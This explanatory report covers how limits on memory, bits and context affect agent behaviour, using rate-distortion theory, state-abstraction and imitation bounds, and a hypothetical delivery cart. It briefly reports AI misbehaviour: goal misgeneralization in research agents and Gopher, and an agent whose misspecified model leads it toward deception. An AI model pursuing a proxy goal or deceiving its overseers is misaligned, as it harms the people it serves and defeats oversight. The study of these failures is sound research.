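# Do agents with limited capacity behave unsafely? Compression, lost detail and misalignment

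## What is a capacity-limited agent, and when is its error a misalignment?

A capacity-limited agent is a decision-making system that cannot store or process enough information to act perfectly. Every agent people have built is capacity-limited, from an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer to a large language model. Such an agent acts on a simplified picture of its surroundings, so it sometimes behaves differently from an agent without limits. AI safety researchers study how to interpret these differences. Most waste a little time or money, some injure people, and some make the agent appear to pursue a goal its designers never wanted.

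The idea of a capacity-limited agent comes from the economist Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this concept to software agents, which generally cannot compute the best course of action over all possible futures and must settle for one that seems adequate given their information and resources.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent receives observations and takes actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The reward is a number that scores what happens. The ideal policy is the one that would score best on the intended objective if the agent had no limits on memory or computation.

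A hypothetical delivery cart must choose "go" or "stop" each time it reaches a corridor. The corridor is empty 99 times out of 100, and the other time a person is standing in it. Going through an empty corridor earns 1 point, stopping earns 0, and driving into a person loses 1,000. The ideal policy is to go when the corridor is empty and stop when it is not, which earns an average of 0.99 points per decision. Always stopping earns 0, and always going averages 0.99 − 10 = −9.01.

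The cart's action depends on its representation, which is its internal description of the situation. A camera may deliver a million pixels while the representation is a single mark, "clear" or "blocked". Fidelity is how much the representation preserves of what matters for the intended objective. It differs from size, so a single mark that tracks the person has perfect fidelity here even though it holds less detail than a map of the floor tiles, which has no fidelity.

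### Five kinds of limit

Authors divide capacity in different ways. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes any physically possible agent as having three finite quantities: memory, speed of computation, and the bandwidth of its channel to the world. This section divides capacity more finely, into the five limits below, because they cause different failures and researchers study them with different tools.

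The first is bits per decision. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, limit how much information can pass from what an agent has inferred about its environment to what it does. They measure this by the rate, the average number of bits about the situation that the action carries. Standard models of Bayesian decision-making set no such limit. In theirs, the agent gives up some reward to lower the rate. The ideal cart needs only about 0.08 bits per decision because the corridor is so rarely occupied, but a cart with zero bits must behave the same way whether or not a person is there.

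An agent may also have a limited number of distinguishable states. When it has too few, it treats different situations as the same and must act the same way in each, which is known as state merging. The limit applies to memory as much as to perception. For example, a cart with four internal states and no outside cue cannot count to five, so it cannot inspect a side door on every fifth pass.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their number and arrangement limit which policies the model can express. Suppose the cart's controller has one parameter, a brightness level below which it stops. It will stop for a dark coat on a grey floor, but no setting makes it also stop for a white coat and still drive through the empty corridor.

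Some agents plan with a model of the world chosen from a set of candidates. If none of the candidates is accurate, the model is misspecified. For example, if all of a cart's candidate models assume that a corridor is empty after six o'clock, the cart will attribute anything it sees there after six to camera noise. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent with a misspecified model. The agent cannot believe that the risk of being caught is high enough to deter it from deception, however high the risk really is.

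Context length is the amount of text a language model can take in at once. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) counts it among an agent's constraints, along with sensor bandwidth, the set of available actions and the budget for updating. If a language model steers the cart, and its operators told it at the start of the shift to stop for people, several hours of log entries may push that instruction out of its context. Context compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a short summary, may also lose the instruction.

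A cart can collide with someone for reasons unrelated to capacity. Its lens may be dirty, its training data may have included no people, or its designers may have written an objective that rewards speed without penalizing collisions. If the cart had perfect observations, unlimited training data and the right objective, any remaining shortfall from the ideal policy would be due to capacity. Sensor bandwidth is a borderline case. *Artificial Agency Program* treats it as a capacity, but this report treats it as a property of the sensor, because fixing it requires a better camera rather than a bigger controller.

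Too little training data is the cause most easily mistaken for a capacity limit. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Longer training episodes fixed this by giving agents more varied experience, and an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

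### Harmless errors, unsafe behaviour and misalignment

If the cart stops for a shadow and delivers a parcel a minute late, it has made a harmless error. Driving into a person is unsafe, whatever the cause. Misalignment is the systematic pursuit of something other than the intended objective. Suppose the cart learned in empty corridors to keep its wheels turning. This is a proxy objective, which agrees with the intended one as long as nobody is in the way. When someone steps out, the misaligned cart detects the person and keeps driving.

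Unsafe behaviour and misalignment can each occur without the other. A delivery cart that treats "empty" and "occupied" as the same state may hurt someone even though its only goal is to make deliveries. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression after asking the user for two unknown values. When they then gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked redundant questions, such as what 6 was. It behaved as though its goal were to ask the user at least one question, which is the wrong goal but hurts nobody.

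The distinction between incompetence and misalignment matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world changes and a model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would probably reduce incompetent failures, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

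Shah and colleagues describe a single agent that showed both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated a large negative score, although it could observe the penalties as it received them.

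### When a systematic error looks like another goal

These cases are clear because the researchers knew what the agent could do. Often nobody knows this, and a consistent error could then come from either limited capacity or misalignment.

One proposal is to go by consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sample a model's answers to the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

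$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

One account divides an agent's error into bias and variance. Bias is the part that recurs in every sample, and it is treated as misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Variance is the part that changes from sample to sample, and it is compared to an industrial accident. On this account, a cart that hits the person in all 30 trials is misaligned, while one that hits them in 3 of 30 is accident-prone.

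In a capacity-limited agent, high bias can come from misalignment or from simple incapacity. For example, a cart that cannot tell an occupied corridor from an empty one, and so always goes, will hit the person 30 times out of 30 when the corridor is occupied. This error is pure bias, even though it comes from the cart's inability to tell the two situations apart.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identified a second problem with the measure in the multiple-choice tests where each sample is a single letter. When a model's most frequent answer is correct, the bias term is zero and all of the error on that question counts as variance. A model that is right 29 times in 30 and one that is right 16 times in 30 therefore both get a variance share of about 1 on that question. Hägele and colleagues sum variance and error over all questions before dividing, so a question with one stray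 answer adds little to the totals, but the share still does not measure how often a model departs from its most frequent answer.

Shah and colleagues instead use competence as the criterion. They say an agent has a wrong goal only if it could have pursued the intended goal in that setting, and they count it as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. The cart with the single brightness level has a capability failure under this test, since no tuning will make it stop for white coats alone. The cart that registers the person and goes has a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Their definition of a wrong goal does not require the agent to contain any inner representation of a goal.

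*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a statistical test of whether a path through a gridworld is better explained by a goal-directed agent or by a mere device. The test classified a policy that walked to the wrong place as an agent, and a policy that got stuck as a non-agent. A cart that treats two states as the same and drives steadily to the far end of the corridor would presumably also pass as an agent, so the test is better at detecting policies that get stuck than policies that cannot tell states apart.

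The boundary is harder to find outside such small worlds. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in realistic settings a wrong goal often comes with incompetence, and that nobody can yet show conclusively that the known examples involve a learned goal. Researchers also use "misalignment" in different ways. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes a line of research on "capability-driven" misalignment, which covers hallucination and other results of an agent's limitations, but its own classification separates malfunction from misalignment, as this report does.

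In disputed cases, it also helps to compare the agent's behavior with the best policy its capacity allows, if someone can calculate that policy. This policy may be far from the ideal one. A cart with zero bits per decision has to act the same way in both situations, and with the rewards above its best choice is always to stop. If it always goes, its capacity does not explain the collisions, and the fault must lie in its training or its objective. If the designers had set the penalty for a collision at 50 instead of 1,000, always going would earn 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 points on average and beat always stopping. The best policy for the zero-bit cart would then be to keep going even when it hits people. A cart with unlimited capacity would stop for people under either penalty, so the designers' careless figure does harm only when capacity is too limited. No one knows how to compute the best policy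 within a large language model's limits, so for these models the comparison can guide thinking but cannot yet be used as a test.

### Why a larger agent does not remove the limit

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why giving an agent more capacity can only push its limit back. It contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a large collection of possible worlds and discards those that the evidence rules out. Emmy cannot store even one possible world exactly, so the true world is not in her collection.

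Limited capacity is a tighter constraint when an agent must also model itself. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and a complete model of the agent would be as big as the agent. Adding memory doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to model that memory too.

Giving every agent infinite computing power does not restore the guarantees. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, because AIXI itself is uncomputable, an AIXI agent whose world contains another AIXI agent is in an environment it does not consider. Theorems that assume the true environment is among those it considers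 then no longer apply.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) turned the disparity in size between agent and world into an empirical claim, the big world hypothesis. Javed had presented it in a talk the year before. According to the summary by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, the claim is that an agent is often thousands of times smaller than its world or more, too small to represent the best policy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world contains many other agents, so any one agent's approximations will be severe. Growth in capacity is therefore partly self-defeating. If every cart in a building doubles its memory, each cart also has to deal with other carts that are more complicated.

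Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, conclude that such an agent cannot store everything the world offers and needs to keep learning. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the world looks ever-changing to an agent so much smaller than it. The hypothesis applies to many problems, but not all. The corridor with two situations is a small world, since one bit is enough to represent it. A real corridor would need more, because it has children, mirrors and wheelchairs in it.

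*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) formalises the idea. Earlier experiments imposed limits by hand, for instance on storage, compute or energy. In this paper, the limit arises because the agent is part of its environment. The environment is a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule and can together carry out any computation. Conway's Game of Life, where each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours, is an example. The agent is a finite patch of this grid, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state, and the grid's rule computes every step the agent takes.

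They prove that such an agent sees only part of its environment and that the size of its internal state space sets a finite limit on its capacity. The agent therefore cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs, including any behaviour that repeats with a period longer than that size. It also runs slowly, since the grid may need several steps to simulate one step of the agent. This slowness partly answers the objection to the argument from size that a small agent could hold a short, exact description of a large world with simple laws. The agent could perhaps hold the description, but it would struggle to run it fast enough to predict events before they happen.

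To say how much a larger agent gains, they define a quantity named interactivity. Write $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ for the same length when the program may consult $y$. Then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

which is high when an agent's behaviour is complex and yet predictable from its past. For an agent of capacity $C$, the highest achievable interactivity lies, up to constants, between a fixed fraction of $C$ and $C$ itself. More capacity always buys more, and there is always a ceiling. An agent that seeks interactivity also does worse if it ever stops learning. In a small experiment, where networks at most four layers deep observed only their own actions, linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while nonlinear ones collapsed.

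These results are about adaptability, and their proofs involve neither reward nor harm. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptive behaviour as speculative. The theorem on capacity shows that there are some behaviours an agent cannot produce, but it doesn't identify them. Stopping for a person takes very little capacity, so a cart far smaller than its world can do it if its representation preserves whether a person is there.

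## How much does an agent lose when its policy is compressed?

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which shortens data by discarding some of its detail. Claude Shannon set it out in 1959 for communication. Researchers apply it to agents by treating a policy as a channel that carries information from the situation to the action. For each level of capacity, the theory gives the smallest loss of reward any policy could achieve. Capacity here means bits per decision or, for agents still learning about their environment, the total information they can acquire.

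### Rate and distortion

The rate of a policy is the mutual information between the state $S$ (the situation the agent is in) and its action $A$:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in that state, and $P(a)$ is how often it takes $a$ overall. If the agent behaves the same way in every state, the fraction $\pi(a\mid s)/P(a)$ is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the rate is zero bits. If there are two equally likely states, and the agent always takes one action in the first and another in the second, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and the rate is one bit.

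Distortion is what compression costs, such as the average reward lost. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is the lowest rate at which a policy can keep its average distortion down to $D$:

$$R(D)=\min_{\pi}\, I(S;A)\quad\text{subject to average distortion}\le D$$

The inverse of $R(D)$ is the distortion-rate function $D(R)$, the lowest average distortion possible with at most $R$ bits. An engineer would use $R(D)$ to choose hardware for a tolerable loss, and $D(R)$ to predict the loss on existing hardware. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) notes that $R(D)$ never rises with $D$ and is convex. Each further cut in distortion therefore takes at least as many bits as the previous cut of the same size.

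### The compressed policy

Instead of a hard limit, suppose that information has a price. The agent then maximises its expected reward minus $1/\beta$ times its rate:

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(S;A)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty per unit of information is $1/\beta$, so a high $\beta$ means a small penalty. The simplest unit of information here is the nat, which uses natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

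At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another within a state. Moving probability towards action $a$ in state $s$ brings in $Q(s,a)$ and adds $\ln[\pi(a\mid s)/P(a)]$ to the information. It also changes $P(a)$, but that effect cancels out in the derivative. The net gain must therefore be the same for every action the agent uses in that state:

$$Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}=\text{constant for each } s$$

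Solving for $\pi$ gives the compressed policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) derives this formula using Lagrange multipliers. It also shows that $1/\beta$ is the slope of the curve of reward against information, which is the extra reward that one more unit of capacity would bring.

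In this formula, the exponential gives more weight to actions that bring high reward in the current state, and $P(a)$ gives more weight to actions that the agent takes often across all states. When $\beta$ is near zero, the exponential is close to 1 for every action and the agent follows its habits. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential dominates and the agent responds to the state. $P(a)$ and the policy depend on each other, so they are usually computed together with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts from a guess at $P(a)$, computes the policy, recalculates $P(a)$ from that policy and repeats until neither changes.

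Take a task with two equally likely states and two actions, where the action that matches the state earns 1 and the other earns 0. By symmetry, $P(a)$ is one half for both actions, so the agent chooses the matching action with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$.

| β | Right action | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| no limit | 100% | 1 |

The first 0.16 bits raise accuracy by 23 percentage points, the next 0.56 bits by 22, and the last 0.28 bits by only 5. At β = 1, the 73% policy scores higher than a perfectly accurate one after subtracting the information each uses, in nats, from its reward. The 73% policy scores 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62, and the perfect policy would score 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

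### Why a tight limit favours habit

If one state is more common than the other, the compressed agent makes mistakes more often in the less common one. Suppose the first state now occurs 80% of the time. At β = 3 the compressed agent is right 99% of the time in the common state but only 80% of the time in the other. An agent that ignored $P(a)$ and used the exponential alone would be right 95% of the time in both. Both agents average 95% accuracy, but the compressed one needs only 0.45 bits per decision instead of 0.50 because it concentrates its errors in the less common state.

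When the penalty on information is high enough, the agent stops responding to the state. In this example, that happens whenever β is below ln 4, or about 1.39. The agent then always takes the action that suits the common state, which is right 80% of the time and uses zero bits.

Lai and Gershman tested for this pull in 200 people recruited online. The participants learned by trial and error which of three keys earned a reward for each picture. In one task, a tighter time limit made them press their most frequent key more often for a picture where it was wrong. In another task, where some pictures had more than one correct key, people whose choices depended less on the picture leaned more strongly towards the common key (a correlation of −0.82). Part of that correlation may come from calculating both measures from the same choices. Among these people, those who leaned more on the common key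 also gained more reward from the change in the task, so the habit helped them cope with the limit.

Most participants earned less than the best policy at their rate would have earned. The formula thus explains the direction of their errors better than the size of those errors. Lai and Gershman suggest that other kinds of repetition, such as motor habits, may account for some of the remaining error.

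Artificial agents can also fall short of the best compressed policy. In their 2023 paper on limited cognitive load, Arumugam and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among three slot machines that it believed would pay −1, 0 and 1 on average, with equal uncertainty about each. When the penalty for using information was small, the agent explored. With a moderate penalty it settled on the third machine, and with a very large penalty it chose among all three at random. Always choosing the third machine would have been better than choosing at random, because it also requires no information and pays 1 on average instead of 0. The likely cause is the algorithm, which starts from equal probabilities and runs for a fixed number of rounds. When the penalty is large, each round barely changes those probabilities. If so, the agent chose badly because its computation was unfinished, not because its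 bits per decision were limited.

### Decisions that affect later decisions

In these examples, no choice affects later ones. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* restricts its model to such tasks for simplicity. In sequential tasks, $Q(s,a)$ depends on what the agent will do later, and $P(s)$ depends on which states its actions lead to, so compressing the policy changes both. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues point out that this differs from the standard rate-distortion problem, where the data and the measure of distortion stay fixed.

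In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Fox (2016) studied agents that must decide both what to notice and what to do. He found that the problem has many local optima, policies that no small change can improve even though a better one exists. An agent has no reason to notice information that it never uses, and it cannot use information that it never notices. For example, a delivery cart that never slows at doorways gains nothing by watching the doors, and if it doesn't watch them, a rule for slowing at open ones is useless. Changing only one of these behaviors doesn't help, so the cart may keep a poor policy even when it has enough capacity to watch the doors and slow at open ones.

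Fox also notes that the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with it. There is therefore no universal figure for how much performance an agent loses with each bit. The loss depends on the task and on whether the agent needed that bit to choose its action.

### Learning a simpler world

An agent that does not know its environment must gather information about it. In posterior sampling, a standard method, the agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), it draws one environment at random according to these probabilities. It then follows the best policy for that environment and updates the probabilities using what it observes. In a complicated environment, the agent keeps trying to learn every detail, including details that don't matter.

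*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) adds a step called value-equivalent sampling. The agent first works out the best lossy compression of its beliefs about the environment. It then draws a possible environment as before, replaces it with the compressed version and follows the ideal policy for that version. The simpler environment is the agent's learning target. Herbert Simon said in his Nobel lecture that a decision maker can look for the best solution to a simplified world or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent looks for the best solution to a simplified world in order to get a satisfactory solution to the more realistic one.

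To choose the target, they apply the rate-distortion function to whole environments. Write $M^*$ for the true environment and $\tilde M$ for the simpler one:

$$R(D)=\min_{\tilde M}\, I(M^*;\tilde M)\quad\text{subject to average } d(M^*,\tilde M)\le D$$

One choice of the distortion $d$ is the square of the largest gap between the ideal action values, $Q^*(s,a)$, in the two environments, taken over all steps, states and actions. A detail that changes no action value, such as the colour of a corridor's walls, adds no distortion, so the agent can leave it out.

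Their other choice of distortion builds on the value equivalence principle of Christopher Grimm and colleagues. Planning methods estimate the value of a state by adding its immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Two models of the world are value-equivalent if this calculation produces the same results with either model, for chosen sets of policies and value functions. If the sets include every possible policy and value function, only the true model is equivalent to the environment. With smaller sets, more models are equivalent to it, which allows more compression. The choice of sets therefore determines what the agent can safely forget.

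Arumugam and Van Roy then limit the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with following the ideal policy from the first episode. For an agent that can acquire at most $R$ units of information over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they show that the average regret satisfies

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Gamma K R}\;+\;2K(H+1)\sqrt{D(R)}$$

The first term is the regret from learning the simpler environment. $\Gamma$ is an assumed upper bound on the squared regret per unit of information gained in an episode. The second term is the regret from having learned a simplification. With more capacity, the first term grows because there is more to learn, and the second shrinks because the simplification is more accurate.

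Suppose each episode has 10 steps, each worth at most 1 point, and take Γ = 100, R = 25 and √D = 0.1. The first term is 0.5 points per episode over 10,000 episodes and falls to 0.05 over a million. The second term stays at 2.2 points per episode however long the agent practises. If √D is above about 0.45, the second term alone exceeds 10 points, the most an agent can score in an episode, so any behaviour satisfies the bound.

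The guarantee also depends on the existence of Γ, which Arumugam and Van Roy assume and leave to future work to prove. They consider using their method in large environments an open problem. The limit on distortion is an average, so the model drawn for one episode may have much higher distortion than $D$.

Their motivating example shows a further difficulty, which is that small losses can add up. An agent faces many subtasks at once, and the $n$th gives a reward of at most $1/n$. They argue that the agent can learn the first few and neglect the rest because the remaining rewards are negligible. With 1,000 subtasks, however, the first ten give at most 2.9 in total and the other 990 give at most 4.6. If every subtask can give its maximum, an agent that learns only the first ten may miss most of the available reward. The distortion measure would include this loss if it compared total values,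 but a designer who judged each omission separately would overlook it.

### Closeness to the ideal policy

Several theorems limit how much reward a compressed agent can lose, based on how closely it matches the ideal agent. For long tasks, the match must be extremely close to keep that limit low.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied state merging. They merge two states only if the ideal action values in them differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The agent then plans in the smaller world and acts in the real one. With rewards between 0 and 1, its loss from any starting state is at most

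$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent must wait for it. A reward of 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

In the proof, errors from merging build up over future steps, so the values in the smaller world may be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one, each by that amount, which gives the factor of 2. It may then make a mistake of this size at every step, which gives the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

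As Abel and colleagues say, the bound is meaningless once it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could earn. That happens when $\varepsilon$ is at least $(1-\gamma)/2$. With γ = 0.99, the range of possible values is 100, and merging states whose values differ by 0.005, or one part in 20,000 of that range, gives a bound of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. No policy can lose more than that.

A designer usually doesn't know the ideal action values in advance, so Abel and colleagues also consider merging states that have similar immediate rewards and similar probabilities of leading to each next state. The bound for this method is much weaker and grows with the number of states. In a world of 100 states with γ = 0.95, it becomes meaningless once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.000013.

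An agent can do well even when the bound is uninformative. Abel and colleagues merged states in five small simulated worlds with γ = 0.95, where the bound becomes uninformative at ε = 0.025. In a grid of 40 cells with rewards along the top, every cell in a row has the same value, so merging each row leaves 10 states and loses no reward. In a world with random connections between its states, performance fell gradually as $\varepsilon$ rose, because many policies were nearly ideal. In the Taxi task, where the agent must pick up and deliver passengers, performance held steady until $\varepsilon$ passed a point between 0.02 and 0.025. It then dropped sharply, and the agent earned no reward once merging removed a distinction it needed to complete the trip. The bound for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ is the same in all these worlds, so it can't be used to predict whether performance will decline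 gradually or collapse.

Measuring closeness between policies, instead of between states, leads to a similar problem. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, define distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the ideal policy always takes one action and the agent takes it with probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$. They prove that an agent limited to $R$ bits loses at most

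$$\frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss unless the agent takes the ideal action more than 99.98% of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be vacuous at low rates and offer a second inequality for that case. The second inequality doesn't help at this value of γ, because it is tighter only where both bounds exceed the maximum loss.

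Their simulations also show that the loss depends on the task. An agent started in the centre of a three-by-three grid and had to reach a goal in one of two places. When the goals were on opposite edges, one bit was almost enough, since the agent only had to know whether to go up or down. With less than one bit, its performance fell steeply. At low capacity it did worse than an agent whose goals were in adjacent corners, even though the corner task takes more information to solve perfectly. The routes to adjacent corners overlap, so an imprecise policy can still work for both goals.

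The best-known bound of this kind comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that the agent departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the states the expert visits. The chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake the agent may be in a state that the expert never visited, where its training tells it nothing, and it may lose up to $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

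$$T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon$$

For a 100-step task and an agent that agrees with the expert 99% of the time, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This equals the loss from failing at every step, so the bound doesn't rule out even the worst case.

The actual loss depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. For an agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 if each mistake adds 1 to the loss and the agent then returns to the expert's path. The expected loss is about 37 if the first mistake is permanent and every step from then on adds 1. The agent's agreement score on the expert's path is the same in both cases. That score is an average over the states the expert visits, so it also gives almost no weight to rare dangers.

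### Plans the agent cannot finish

An agent that cannot match the ideal policy may not do best by coming as close to it as possible. In economics, *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) showed that when one condition for the best outcome cannot hold, satisfying the others is not in general the best response. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and nobody can make it stop. Competition would normally be an improvement, but here it would lower prices, raise output and put more waste in the river. Until someone can control the pollution, the monopoly's restricted output may be better.

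The same reasoning applies to a policy whose steps depend on one another. Suppose a delivery cart can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 6. The short route has two junctions, each with a sign showing the correct turn, which is equally likely to be left or right. A wrong turn at either junction leaves the cart stuck with no points. The long route has no junctions. Under the ideal policy, the cart takes the short route and reads both signs.

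A cart limited to 0.16 bits at each junction can turn correctly at most 73% of the time. At that accuracy, it completes the short route 53% of the time and earns 5.3 points on average, so it should take the long route. With 0.72 bits at each junction, it turns correctly 95% of the time and earns 9.1 points on average on the short route, so it should take the short route. The two routes are equally good when the cart turns correctly about 77% of the time.

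If the designers train the limited cart to agree with the ideal policy, it will choose the short route every time. The ideal cart always starts that way, so copying its first step takes no information. The limited cart then fails to copy the later turns, which depend on the signs. It would earn more on the long route, but that route disagrees with the ideal policy at the first step.

In his essay *Against Mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent imitating a more capable person may start something that the person could finish and the agent cannot. The agent may then do worse than if it had never tried to imitate the person, or had followed a plan suited to its own abilities.

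Imitation still has a safety advantage, because the designers don't have to write down everything they care about. If they reward the cart for results instead, it can learn to prefer the long route, but it will also exploit any mistake in the reward. The objection to imitation is also weaker when the agent is nearly as capable as the expert, like the cart that turns correctly 95% of the time, or when it can undo what it has started. If the limited cart could reverse out of a wrong turn and lose 1 point, the short route would be the better choice for it too.

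An agent also needs a good estimate of its abilities to make a plan that suits them. If the cart turns correctly 73% of the time but its planner assumes 95%, it will take the short route and earn 5.3 points instead of the expected 9.1.

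## When does a capacity limit cause disaster instead of a small loss?

A capacity limit usually reduces an agent's reward only slightly. It can cause disaster if a danger is so rare that the agent ignores it to save capacity. It can also do so in an unstable environment, where small errors grow by themselves, if the agent learns about them too slowly to correct them. Economists have worked out when a limited agent ignores a rare danger, and control engineers have worked out how much information it takes to steer an unstable system.

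### When an agent ignores a rare danger

Suppose that each time the delivery cart reaches the corridor, a person is there with probability $\varepsilon$. The cart loses $L$ points if it hits them and $c$ points if it stops for an empty corridor. As in the compressed-policy formula, it also loses $1/\beta$ points for each nat of information it uses. A cart that always goes needs no information, so the cart should look for people only if $L$ is large enough that looking saves more points than it loses.

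Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, found the general condition. In the theory of rational inattention, a decision maker chooses what to learn and pays for information in this way. The compressed-policy formula gives the right probabilities for the actions an agent uses, but it doesn't identify those actions. Always going satisfies the formula, and so does always stopping. Caplin and colleagues therefore put the formula back into the agent's objective, which becomes

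$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_s P(s)\,\ln\sum_a P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

They then ask whether the agent would gain by giving a little more probability to some action $b$. At the best policy it cannot gain, so every action must satisfy

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}{\sum_a P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}\;\le\;1$$

with equality for the actions it uses. If the left side is below 1, the agent never takes action $b$ in any situation.

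For a cart that always goes, the sum in the denominator is just $e^{\beta Q(s,\text{go})}$. Let $b$ be stopping. In an empty corridor, stopping earns $c$ less than going, so the fraction is $e^{-\beta c}$. In an occupied corridor, stopping earns $L$ more, so the fraction is $e^{\beta L}$. Always going is therefore the best policy exactly when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-\beta c}+\varepsilon\, e^{\beta L}\;\le\;1$$

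A cart that meets this condition drives into everyone it encounters, even if its camera shows them clearly. With β = 1, c = 1 and ε = one in a million, it does so for any loss up to about 13.4 points.

This threshold is low because a rare alarm carries little information on average. To know for certain whether the corridor is occupied, the cart needs about $\varepsilon(\ln(1/\varepsilon)+1)$ nats per trip. That comes to 14.8 nats, and a loss of 14.8 points, for each person it meets. Perfect detection is therefore worthwhile once the penalty for a collision exceeds 14.8 points, and imperfect detection becomes worthwhile at 13.4. As the penalty rises above the threshold, collisions quickly become rare. The cart hits 53% of the people it meets when the penalty is 14 points, 19% when it is 15, and about 0.1% when it is 20.

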